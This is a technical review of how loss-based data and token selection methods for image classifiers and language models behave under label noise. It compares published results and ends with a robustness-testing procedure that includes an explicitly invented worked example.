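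Both rank scores beat random pruning in every row with added or human errors, and they lost little or nothing on the original labels. On the ambiguous photographs of Food-101, DR-IS matched random pruning because photographs whose labels differed from a separately trained network's predictions were as common in the subset it selected as in the whole dataset.

These pruned runs trained for as many steps as a run on the full dataset, so they don't show that pruning saves training time. When few labels were wrong, they also showed no gain over using all the data. On the original CIFAR-10 labels, training on the full dataset gave 93.7% accuracy, while training on the quarter selected by TRV gave 86.4%.

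In the runs on all the CIFAR-10N photographs, the DR-IS sampler reached 89.2% accuracy with the majority-vote labels, and uniform sampling reached 88.7%. With the "worst" labels, the sampler reached 76.1% and uniform sampling 63.7%, but uniform sampling reached 77.0% when stopped at its best epoch. On real human errors, the sampler mostly gives the same benefit as well-timed early stopping. It doesn't need a clean test set to find the best epoch, which someone with no trusted labels would not have.

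### Where the rank scores fail

TRV stops working when the error rate is high and the kept share is large. Suppose mean ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the mislabelled examples have the highest ranks. A rule that keeps the middle half takes examples with mean ranks from 0.25 to 0.75. With 40% errors, every example above 0.60 is mislabelled, so wrong labels make up 0.15/0.50, or 30%, of what the rule keeps. Under these assumptions, TRV starts to keep wrong labels once the error rate exceeds half of the discarded share, which is 37.5% when it keeps a quarter of the data, 25% when it keeps half and 12.5% when it keeps three quarters.

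Accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong, on the photographs with the largest gradients, follow this rule of thumb fairly well.

| Share kept | Random | AUM | DR-IS | TRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65.3% | 76.8% | 70.9% | 80.3% |
| 50% | 65.4% | 84.1% | 69.9% | 78.0% |
| 75% | 62.1% | 77.7% | 65.9% | 71.1% |

AUM selects easy examples first and wrongly labeled ones last, so it does best when half or more of a dataset with wrong labels must be kept. DR-IS fails at lower error rates than TRV. With 50% of labels wrong, training on a quarter of the data chosen by DR-IS gave results 5.7 points worse than using a random quarter, while a quarter chosen by TRV still gave results 7.5 points better.

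Both scores handle human errors worse than the rule of thumb suggests. For the "worst" CIFAR-10N labels, of which 40% are wrong, the rule predicts that about 11% of the TRV quarter is mislabelled, but the measured share was 34%. Proxies rank these plausible mistakes at the top less consistently. DR-IS did better, with 30%, while AUM kept only 1.4% wrong labels and won by more than five points.

DR-IS selects more wrong labels when it scores examples too late, because the proxies memorise wrong labels at different times and start to disagree about them. In a single run with 25% wrong labels, the share of wrong labels in the selected quarter rose from 4.8% when scores came from epoch 10 to 12.4% when they came from epoch 30. Extra proxies improve the score before memorisation but make it worse afterwards. With eight proxies, the share rose from 3.4% to 20.9% between the same epochs, and scores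 from epoch 100 gave 31.7%, more than the 25% expected from random selection.

Horváth and colleagues fixed epoch 20 in advance for CIFAR and have no rule for choosing the epoch on a new dataset. They haven't tested the scores on anything as large as ImageNet. Their experiments don't include DUAL, which has the same problem of choosing an epoch but uses one model instead of three.

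## Selecting text and tokens for language models

A language model learns from text split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the token that comes next is the recorded label. A passage of 1,024 tokens is therefore about a thousand classification problems. Each problem has about 50,000 classes for GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments.

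Most next-word predictions have more than one reasonable answer. After "She opened the", the next word might be "door" 40% of the time and "umbrella" 2%. A model that has learnt these probabilities exactly has a loss of 0.92 on "door" and 3.91 on "umbrella", though neither word is a mistake. High loss is therefore often due to ambiguity.

Corrupted text is another source of noise. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trace nonsense in web text to decoding errors, abandoned pages and websites' defences against automated copying. They note that some of it often stays in the training data because computing resources are limited.

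Selection can apply to whole sequences or to single tokens. Dropping a token usually removes only its loss. The token stays in the input used to predict later tokens, so the forward pass is as long as before. Token selection is therefore mainly meant to improve the model rather than to speed up training.

### Four kinds of token

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss of individual tokens during training. They further trained TinyLlama, a pre-trained model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. They saved a copy of the model after every billion tokens and measured each copy's loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens.

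| Loss over training | Share of tokens | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Always low | 51% | already learnt |
| Falling | 26% | the model is learning them |
| Rising | 12% | unclear |
| Always high | 11% | mostly impossible to predict |

The model never trained on these tokens, so it could not memorise them. The losses of many tokens in the always-low and always-high groups also kept fluctuating. Lin and colleagues examined these tokens and found that many were noisy.

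At the start, 37% of the tokens had a high loss, and about 30% of those never improved. By the end, 23% of all tokens had a high loss, which had either stayed high or risen. If a rule kept the fifth of tokens with the highest loss at that point, all of them could be tokens that the extra training had not helped with.

### Excess loss

Rho-1 scores each token by its *excess loss*, the current model's loss minus the reference model's loss, which is the RHO-LOSS score applied to single tokens. It averages the training loss over only the highest-scoring 60% or 70% of tokens. Nonsense and unusual but reasonable words tend to have a high loss under both models, so their excess loss is small.

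Mindermann and colleagues trained the RHO-LOSS reference model on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. Lin and colleagues instead trained theirs on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematics, some written by GPT models and some curated by hand. A high excess loss therefore also means that the token resembles this better data.

On nine mathematics tests, TinyLlama averaged 21.6% after further training on all tokens and 38.1% after further training on the selected 60%. Mistral-7B, a larger model, averaged 55.8% and 66.2%, respectively. The gains shrank to 6.2 points for TinyLlama and 2.7 for Mistral-7B when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on the same 69,000 worked solutions.

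The ordinary runs did not use the half billion curated tokens, so these comparisons mix the benefit of selection with the benefit of extra data. When Lin and colleagues tried the method without a high-quality reference set, the average gain was at most 3.3%, which suggests that the curated data account for much of the larger gains. They added no artificial noise, so the results do not measure how well excess loss filters out wrong tokens.

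### Why RHO-LOSS failed on one language model and worked on another

A year earlier, Kaddour and colleagues had found no gain from RHO-LOSS when training BERT on a fixed time budget. It did not beat ordinary training on validation loss on web pages, on books with Wikipedia, or on a mixed collection that included code and scientific articles. After 24 hours on web text, RHO-LOSS averaged 58.7 on SuperGLUE, a harder set of language tests than GLUE, compared with 58.6 for ordinary training.

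The two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Kaddour and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the method selects | sequences of 128 tokens | single tokens |
| Share kept | 10% in the test that ignored selection time | 60% or 70% |
| Starting point | an untrained model | a pre-trained model |
| Reference model's data | held-out text | curated mathematics |
| Main comparison | same training time | same amount of text |

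Selecting single tokens does not seem to be enough. In *ESLM*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) used Rho-1 to train a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. The reference model was another GPT-2, trained ordinarily on the same mixture of text. Including the reference model's operations, Rho-1 needed 12% more arithmetic operations than ordinary training to reach the same validation loss, and it took 17.9 hours instead of 5.3.

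The curated reference data are therefore the most likely reason for the 2024 gains, but the comparison is not conclusive because Bal and colleagues also started from an untrained model. Excess loss is reasonable to try with a small body of text that resembles the intended use, but the evidence for it is weak without such text.

### Token selection in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a pre-trained model on instructions with example answers, and only the answer tokens count towards the loss. Two 2025 methods adapt excess loss to this setting.

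In *Token Cleaning*, Pang, Di and colleagues (2025) score each token by how much its loss falls between a base model and a reference model they fine-tuned on 10,000 good examples. They describe Rho-1 as keeping the same share of tokens in every example. They instead rank all tokens in the dataset together, so a poor example can lose every token. They call this version fixed-model cleaning.

A second version, self-evolving cleaning, splits the data into five parts and works as follows.

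1. Fine-tune the base model on all answer tokens of the first part. The result is the first reference model.
2. Use the reference model to choose tokens in the next part.
3. Fine-tune the reference model on those tokens, and repeat with the next part.

In the self-evolving version, the last reference model is also the final model. LLaMA-3.2-3B averaged 53.0 on seven tests when the self-evolving version kept 60% of tokens, 52.0 when the fixed version kept 60%, and 49.9 when trained on all tokens. The averages for Mistral-7B, in the same order, were 55.0, 55.2 and 54.1.

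Updating the reference model has a drawback here, as it did for RHO-LOSS on images. Over four rounds, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 45.5 to 51.1, but the score on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 57.3 to 56.2. Pang and colleagues' explanation is that where the first reference model is good, it selects good tokens and improves, and where it is poor, its selections make it worse.

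A stronger reference model does not always give better results either. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 11 points higher on MMLU than the small reference model, but selecting tokens with it left the fine-tuned model's MMLU score unchanged. On TyDiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, the stronger model itself scored lower than the small one (21.6 against 41.2), and fixed-model cleaning with it gave a score of 39.2 instead of 52.6.

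Pang and colleagues also derive a bound on the error. With M tokens, a share η of them noisy, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

η + √(2 ln(4/δ) / M)

Cleaning lowers the first term and raises the second, because fewer tokens remain. With ten million tokens, 60% kept and δ = 0.05, cleaning lowers the bound if it reduces the noise rate by more than about 0.03 percentage points. This threshold is very low, but it relies on the proof's assumption that tokens are independent draws, which neighbouring words are not. In this bound, a token is noisy if it should not have been a training target, so correct but uninformative words also count as noise.

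The other method, *ssToken* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), does not use a separate reference model. It scores each token by its loss under an earlier copy of the model minus its loss under the current one, which favours tokens on which the model has recently improved. It then averages this with a second score, the share of the token's attention that goes to the instruction in one of the model's deeper layers. The table gives the paper's averages over ten tests. All the selection methods kept 60% of tokens, except on Qwen-2.5-14B, where they kept 80%.

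| Model | All tokens | Random tokens | Rho-1 | Token Cleaning | ssToken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 50.4 | 49.8 | 51.7 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 57.4 | 59.0 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.7 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 64.5 | 64.6 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 65.8 |

On Qwen-2.5-7B, Rho-1 and Token Cleaning did worse than training on all tokens and about as well as random selection. Much of ssToken's gain comes from one benchmark, TyDiQA, which accounts for more than half of the 2.2-point gain on the smallest model and about four fifths of the 0.8-point gain on Qwen-2.5-7B.

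Both papers started from 50,000 examples that another filter had already picked for quality, and neither added wrong labels, so their results provide little evidence about corrupted data. If training goes through the data several times, ssToken could in principle mistake a memorised nonsense token for one the model has just learnt, because memorising a token also lowers its loss.

### High-loss tokens under noise

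ESLM takes the opposite approach to Rho-1 and keeps the tokens that are hardest for the current model. Its two stages use the same setting α, which is between 0.05 and 0.2 in the main experiments.

1. Run only the first one to three layers of the model on a batch of sequences, score each sequence by its average loss or entropy, and drop the lowest-scoring share α.
2. Run the full model on the remaining sequences, and leave the share α of tokens with the lowest loss or entropy out of the update.

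On clean text, the loss version of ESLM reached the target validation loss with 16% fewer arithmetic operations than ordinary training. Bal and colleagues then replaced some of the target tokens with random tokens from the vocabulary. ESLM needed 5.4% fewer operations than ordinary training on the same noisy data when 5% of the targets were replaced, and 5.8% fewer when 10% were replaced. They conclude that the token selection reduces the effect of the corrupted targets.

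That explanation is hard to accept. A model that has learnt that 5% of targets are random spreads 5% of its probability over about 50,000 tokens. Each token gets a probability of about one in a million, so a random target has a loss of about 13.8. Hardly any correct tokens have a loss that high, so a rule that drops the tokens with the lowest losses keeps nearly every wrong target.

A better explanation is that ESLM drops only a small share of the data. At α = 0.1, the second stage keeps 90% of the tokens, so it can raise the share of wrong targets from 5% to at most 5.6%. The first stage barely changes the share because sequences contain similar numbers of wrong targets. A sequence of 1,024 tokens has about 51 on average and usually between 37 and 65. In the paper's breakdown, selecting sequences alone gives a 15% saving on clean text and selecting tokens alone gives only 2%, so most of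 the saving comes from the first stage, which amplifies noise less.

This amplification barely raises the loss. If a share ε of the targets is random, the best possible model gives every correct token about 1 − ε times its proper probability, which adds −ln(1 − ε) to that token's loss. This is 0.051 at 5% and 0.057 at 5.6%. ESLM is better described as skipping easy text, of which there is a lot, than as selecting hard text. With 5% noise, a rule that kept only the top tenth of tokens could end up with wrong targets in half of its selection.

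Bal and colleagues don't state which α they used in the noisy runs, so the drop from 16% to about 5% may reflect the settings as well as the noise. The saving also doesn't yet make training faster. The 124-million-parameter model took between 9.9 and 11.7 hours to reach the target with ESLM, compared with 5.3 hours with ordinary training, because current hardware handles irregular updates poorly.

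### Nonsense text in pre-training

ESLM's noise changed only the targets, not the text the model reads. Ru and colleagues tested a setting closer to real web data. They trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on 8 billion tokens of web text with added sequences of random tokens. About 100 tokens appeared more often than the others in these sequences, which made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data.

The loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% at 5% noise and by about 1% at 20%. If the same 20% had been random targets scattered through ordinary sentences, the loss would have risen by 0.22 according to the formula above, or about 7% of a loss of 3.

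A model can recognise a nonsense sequence from its first few tokens, so it can learn to expect more nonsense after them without changing its predictions for ordinary sentences. The theoretical analysis of Ru and colleagues likewise assumes that no text could come from both the clean and the random source.

These runs used no selection, and selecting by loss would probably remove much of this protection. The loss on the random sequences fell very slowly during training, so they would stay near the top of any ranking by loss. If a rule kept the tenth of sequences with the highest loss, random sequences could make up half of its selection at 5% noise and all of it at 20%. The model would then train on far less real text.

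A low loss on clean text also doesn't guarantee a useful model. Ru and colleagues tried a second kind of noise, in which the random tokens came from a narrow part of the vocabulary and were easier to predict. This noise raised the clean-text loss less than the first kind did. But when they trained linear classifiers on the models' outputs for four text-classification tasks, the average accuracy was 69.8% for the second kind of noise, compared with 71.2% for clean text and 71.1% to 71.3% for the first kind. The gap to the clean model disappeared when they used a small neural network instead of the linear classifier.

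### A token as target and as context

A language model learns to predict each token in a text and also uses that token as context for predicting later ones. The token's own loss measures only how well the model predicts it, not how much it helps predict later tokens.

In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (September 2026) separated the effects of wrong tokens as targets and as context. In the training text of a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, they replaced about 10% of the tokens with either random tokens or plausible but wrong words that a small language model had ranked between 10th and 50th for that position. For each kind of replacement, they trained three models, with the wrong tokens only as targets, only as context, or in both roles. They measured damage as the rise in loss on clean text compared with a model trained on the original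 text.

Under a model trained on clean text, the original tokens had an average loss of 4.0, the plausible replacements 6.6 and the random ones 17.4. The two kinds of replacement did similar damage when the wrong tokens served as both inputs and targets, as in ordinary training, so the higher loss of the random tokens did not mean more harm.

Plausible replacements did clearly less damage than random ones when they served only as targets, and clearly more when they served only as context. Both results held in two other model families, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and at replacement rates of 10% and 3%.

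A likely reason is that plausible errors are harder for the model to ignore. Suppose "car" is replaced in the sentence "He parked the car and locked its doors". If the new word is "although", the model can learn to ignore it because it makes no sense there. If it is "bicycle", the sentence still looks normal, and the model learns that bicycles have doors.

A further experiment by Yuan and colleagues supports this reading. They chose replacements by how well they fitted the words before them and, separately, the words after them. Replacements that fitted the earlier words better always did less damage as targets. As context, they did slightly less damage if they also fitted the later words, and more if they did not.

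This limits what any token filter can achieve. Yuan and colleagues used the known positions of the plausible replacements to remove exactly those tokens from the loss, as a perfect version of Rho-1's selection would. This recovered none of the damage. GPT-2 did slightly worse than without the filter, and SmolLM2 did equally well with and without it. When they instead kept these tokens in the loss and marked their positions in the model's input, so that later predictions could take the unreliable word into account, they recovered 39% and 41% of the damage in the two models. Markers at random positions recovered nothing.

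They tested the filter only on plausible replacements. It might work better on random tokens, which harm the model mainly when they are used as targets, but random tokens are also the easiest errors to find by other means.

Selection by loss can also pick a correct token only because the text before it is wrong. A separate test replaced stretches of 32 tokens with text from a language model and then returned to the original human text. When the model always chose its most probable token, the generated tokens had an average loss of only 1.2, but they raised the loss of the first human token after them by 9.6. Random tokens raised it by 6.4. A rule that selects tokens with high loss would skip the generated text and select that human token.

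### Reasoning steps and preference labels

Errors in worked solutions behave like plausible replacements. In the solution "3 × 14 = 32, and 32 + 10 = 42", the first 32 is wrong and has a high loss, but everything after it is correct arithmetic and easy to predict. Selection by token loss would train on the mistake and skip the correct step. The mistake barely changes a score for the whole solution, since one token with a loss of 8 adds only 0.04 to the average over 200 tokens. Yuan and colleagues review one study that found that noise consistent with the rest of its sequence does more harm than isolated noise, and another in which masking wrong steps in synthetic reasoning data proved unnecessary when the text marked them as wrong. Where a program can check the final answer, that check is a much better filter than difficulty.

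Learning from preference data is again a two-class problem, because people compare two answers and record which they prefer. A *reward model* learns to give each answer a score r. It usually models the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)) and trains with cross-entropy loss on the recorded choice. An accidental click is random label noise, and a pair on which people's preferences differ is an ambiguous input.

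The earlier calculation for an input that labellers split 70 to 30 therefore applies here. A probability of 0.70 for the majority choice corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, between the two scores. Sampling by gradient norm without correction replaces the odds with their square root, which halves the gap to 0.42. The same happens for every other split, so if people's choices follow the reward model's formula, all the score differences shrink by half. The answers keep their ranking, but a system that weighs reward against something else would give reward too little weight. Top-k selection with a small k pushes the gap on ambiguous pairs towards zero, so it does not preserve even the ranking.

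Correcting weights restore the original gaps, as they do for images. Other methods change the loss instead of the selection. Pang and colleagues list cDPO, robust-DPO and PerpCorrect, which make direct preference optimisation more tolerant of noise. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Asking two or three people about each pair is simpler, and it is the only one of these options that reveals which pairs are ambiguous.

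## Testing a selection method for robustness to noise

A selection method's robustness to noise has depended on the kind of label error, the share of the data it keeps and the comparison run, so a test has to vary all three. The procedure below is for classifiers, and its steps can also be used to check published results. Language models need the same comparison runs but different corrupted data, because a wrong token is also context for later tokens.

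### The datasets

A robustness test can start from a dataset with very few label errors, such as QMNIST for quick runs or CIFAR-10 for longer ones. The method should be run on the original labels as well as on three corrupted copies, since a method that gains accuracy under noise may lose it on clean data. The test should also include a dataset with human labeling errors.

A *random-flip* test gives a random 10% of the training examples labels from other classes, then repeats this with 20%. A paper should state whether the new label can equal the true one. Zhou and colleagues drew new labels from all 100 CIFAR-100 classes, so replacing 20% of the labels made 19.8% wrong. The same procedure would make 18% wrong with ten classes and 10% with two. Horváth and colleagues always chose a different class and gave every method the same list of wrong labels. Most of the measurements below require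 a saved copy of that list.

*Class confusion* errors can be simulated by training a model on the original labels, counting which classes it mixes up on held-out examples, and flipping labels between those classes. Fewer than half of each class's labels should be flipped, so that most stay correct. Flipping 25% of the labels in four of ten equal classes makes 10% of all labels wrong, the same rate as in the first random copy, so a difference in results between the two comes from the kind of error. A harder run can flip 40% of the labels in those four classes, which makes 16% of all labels wrong.

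*Ambiguous inputs.* AmbiguousMNIST is the quickest option. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* has a recipe for other datasets:

1. Remove the inputs on which a pool of voters is already uncertain.
2. Damage the remaining inputs in a controlled way and let every voter label the damaged versions.
3. Record the label of one randomly chosen voter, and keep the average of all the voters' predictions as a soft label.

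The tester then knows both the original class and roughly how the voters split.

A test on human labeling errors can use CIFAR-10N or CIFAR-100N, which *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced. The paper's statistical tests showed that human errors depend on the input and differ substantially from class flips, and existing methods performed very differently on the two. The class-confusion copy therefore can't replace human labels. Some CIFAR-100N photographs fit more than one label, so a mismatch with the original label is not always a mistake.

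Testing a method that uses gradient norms requires one more copy of the dataset, with the errors placed on the examples that have the largest gradient norms under a separate model. Horváth and colleagues found that the top tenths of examples chosen by different models overlapped by only 26% to 28%, so they repeated this test with several models.

### What to record

- The share of wrong labels among the selected examples, at every epoch. For a sampler, count draws. An average over the whole run can hide a rise late in training.
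- The share of wrong labels that the final model predicts. Compare it with the same share for a model trained on the original labels, because similar classes produce some matches by chance.
- Accuracy on clean test data at the end of training. For ambiguous inputs, also record how far the model's probabilities are from the voters' split.
- Accuracy on rare classes. Mindermann and colleagues made classes rare by keeping about 6% of their examples. The test set should keep enough examples of these classes to measure each one separately.

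It helps to repeat every run with several random seeds, giving the method and its baseline the same noise and starting parameters in each repeat. With seven such pairs, Horváth and colleagues could detect a drop of 0.44 points on clean data. It also helps to train new proxies in some repeats. Horváth and colleagues reused the same proxies in most of their experiments, so the spread they reported left out variation between proxies, which they checked separately.

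### Random selection of the same number of examples

The original Selective-Backprop experiments did not compare the method with training on a random part of each batch. Balles, Archambeau and Zappella (2023) made this comparison in *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop*. Across four image datasets and a set of film reviews, Selective-Backprop did not consistently beat random selection.

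Their own method didn't either. It chooses a weighted subset whose average last-layer gradient is close to that of the whole batch. At least at the start of training, this subset estimated the full gradient more accurately than a random one did, while selection by loss estimated it less accurately. A more accurate gradient estimate is therefore weak evidence that a method trains better. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method gave similar results. With 10% label noise, selection by loss did much worse than on clean data.

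The comparison favored Selective-Backprop, because both methods trained on the same number of examples but only Selective-Backprop also needs a scoring pass. That pass takes about a third of the computation of ordinary training, so Selective-Backprop saves computation only if it keeps less than two thirds of the batch.

The random run also needs a suitable learning-rate schedule. In *Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning*, Okanovic, Waleffe and colleagues (2023) trained on a new random subset in every epoch and lowered the learning rate faster, to reach its final value by the end of the shorter run. With a tenth of CIFAR-10 per epoch, this gave 91.7% accuracy, compared with 83.9% from stopping partway through the original schedule. Using the poorly scheduled run as a baseline can therefore overstate a method's advantage over random selection by almost eight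 points.

A random subset redrawn each epoch is a stronger baseline than one chosen once, which suits only methods that also choose once. On ImageNet, training on a new random tenth of the data each epoch gave 66% accuracy, 11 points more than the best competing method. Redrawing was also the most robust of the pruning methods when labels were noisy.

### Uniform training stopped early

Uniform training memorises many wrong labels late in the run, so a selection method can beat it by training less. The fair comparison is a uniform run that stops before it memorises those labels, at a point chosen without clean labels.

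*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner, 2024) found that accuracy on a held-out set with the same kind of noise as the training data often gives a nearly optimal stopping point. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) presents Label Wave, a method that needs no held-out data. It tracks the share of training examples whose predicted class changes from one epoch to the next, and stops training when the smoothed share reaches its first minimum.

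### Equal total computation

Kaddour and colleagues set out accounting rules in their fixed-budget study of BERT:

1. Fix the budget before training and compare the models only when it runs out.
2. Lower the learning rate in the same unit that measures the budget, so that every run completes its schedule.
3. Measure the average time per step on one reference machine, over 1,000 steps, and multiply it by the number of steps. Step counts ignore that some steps take longer, operation counts ignore memory access and communication, and raw clock time varies with whatever else the machine is doing.
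4. Count the time spent on selection. Then repeat the test without counting it, to see whether a method fails because of the examples it selects or because scoring takes too long.

The total compute should also include training the reference model if only one run will use it. Okanovic and colleagues found that choosing a subset of ImageNet can take about 250 minutes, while training on 1% of the data takes 40 minutes.

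Counting the computation used to score examples can reverse a result. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2021), in *How Important is Importance Sampling for Deep Budgeted Training?*, limited several methods to a fixed share of the computation of a full training run. The table shows their results with a learning rate that falls linearly to almost zero.

| Run | Share of full computation, with scoring | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
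|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 20% | 92.8% | 72.0% |
| Selective-Backprop, training on 20% | about 53% | 93.8% | 72.0% |
| Uniform sampling | 50% | 94.0% | 73.9% |

On CIFAR-10, Selective-Backprop is a point ahead if the compute used for scoring is ignored, but slightly behind if it is included. On CIFAR-100 it has no advantage even if that compute is ignored. The learning-rate schedule matters as much as the method. With a step schedule instead, uniform sampling at 20% scored 1.0 point lower on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 points lower on CIFAR-100.

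Methods that take longer than the one under test also need to be compared with it at a similar running time. When Horváth and colleagues cut the full DivideMix method to roughly the running time of their sampler, its accuracy fell from slightly above the sampler's to 83.7%, slightly below it.

### Traps, and how they show

- **Noisy validation labels.** *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues that even a small noisy validation set is reliable for choosing models. Class confusion can break this. Suppose 40% of the dogs in the validation set have the label "cat". A model that calls 90% of dogs "dog" and 10% "horse" matches 54% of the labels. One that calls 86% "dog" and 14% "cat" matches 57%, so it wins despite being less accurate. The sign is a gap between accuracy at the epoch chosen on noisy labels and accuracy at the best epoch. *Benchmarking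 Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports both, together with the average over the last few epochs.
- **Early stopping chosen on the test set.** Balles and colleagues plot the highest test accuracy of each run, which hides any memorisation after that point. The sign is a paper that gives only the best accuracy, or gives the best for its own method and the final one for the baseline. Clean labels can leak in less obvious ways. Baygorrea and Gomes ranked 16 stopping rules that need no clean labels, and tested the winner on different test images and with different seeds. But they used clean labels for the ranking, and they point out that this may favour the chosen rule.
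- **Batch normalisation.** The selected batch may consist mostly of wrong or unusual examples, so its averages differ from those of ordinary data. If the network stores these averages for use at test time, accuracy can fall even when the other parameters are good. To check, recompute the stored averages on ordinary training batches without changing anything else. A jump in accuracy means the averages were at fault. For the scoring pass, Mindermann and colleagues recommend trying both the large batch's own averages and the stored ones.
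- **Proxies scored after memorisation.** The sign is an estimated error rate near zero. A paper should report the wrong-label share for several scoring epochs.
- **A single selection fraction.** In the CIFAR-10 tests of Horváth and colleagues with 25% wrong labels, total rank variance beat the area under the margin by 6 points when they kept a quarter of the data, but lost by 3 points when they kept three quarters. A test should cover at least a tenth, a quarter and a half, and a paper with only one fraction can't show where its method stops working.

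### A hypothetical result

All the numbers in this example are invented. The method trains on the top-scoring quarter of each large batch from a ten-class dataset. Scoring takes 1/3 of the computation of ordinary training, and training on the selected quarter takes 1/4, for a total of 58%. The equal-computation baseline therefore trains on a new random 58% of the data in every epoch. Repeated runs differ by about half a point overall and by three points on the rare classes.

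| Hypothetical data | Wrong labels in the data | Among selected, first 10 epochs | Among selected, last 10 epochs | Wrong labels learnt by the method | Wrong labels learnt by the equal-computation run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 10% | 7% | 15% | 21% | 38% |
| Class confusion | 10% | 13% | 27% | 74% | 52% |
| Human errors | 9% | 11% | 22% | 68% | 57% |

| Hypothetical test accuracy | Method | Random quarter | Random, equal computation | Uniform, stopped early |
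|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 92.4% | 91.0% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Random flips | 88.9% | 85.6% | 86.8% | 88.7% |
| Class confusion | 81.0% | 85.2% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Ambiguous inputs | 84.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Human errors | 86.2% | 85.8% | 87.1% | 87.6% |
| Rare classes only, random flips | 41% | 47% | 52% | 51% |

If a paper reported only the first two rows of accuracies and used a random quarter as the baseline, the method would appear to gain 1.4 and 3.3 points. At equal computation, the gain on the original labels disappears and the gain under random flips shrinks to 2.1 points. Under random flips, the uniform run that stops early matches the method. If that run stops before 58% of the full run, it also uses less computation, so there is no reason to prefer the method even under random flips.

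The method fails on class confusion, where it is 5.1 points behind at equal computation. By the last ten epochs, wrong labels make up 27% of its selection, and the most possible when selecting a quarter of this data is 40%. The final model has learnt 74% of the wrong labels. Human labelling errors show the same pattern more weakly, which suggests that many of them are confusions between similar classes. On ambiguous inputs the method is about a point behind, so it wastes computation there but does little other harm.

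The 11-point loss on rare classes would be easy to miss if those classes are also rare in the test set, because they would then barely affect average accuracy. Before rejecting the method, the tester should rerun the class-confusion copy with half of each batch kept. That lowers the worst-case share of wrong labels from 40% to 20%, but it raises the computation to 83% of ordinary training, so the equal-computation baseline must also use 83%.
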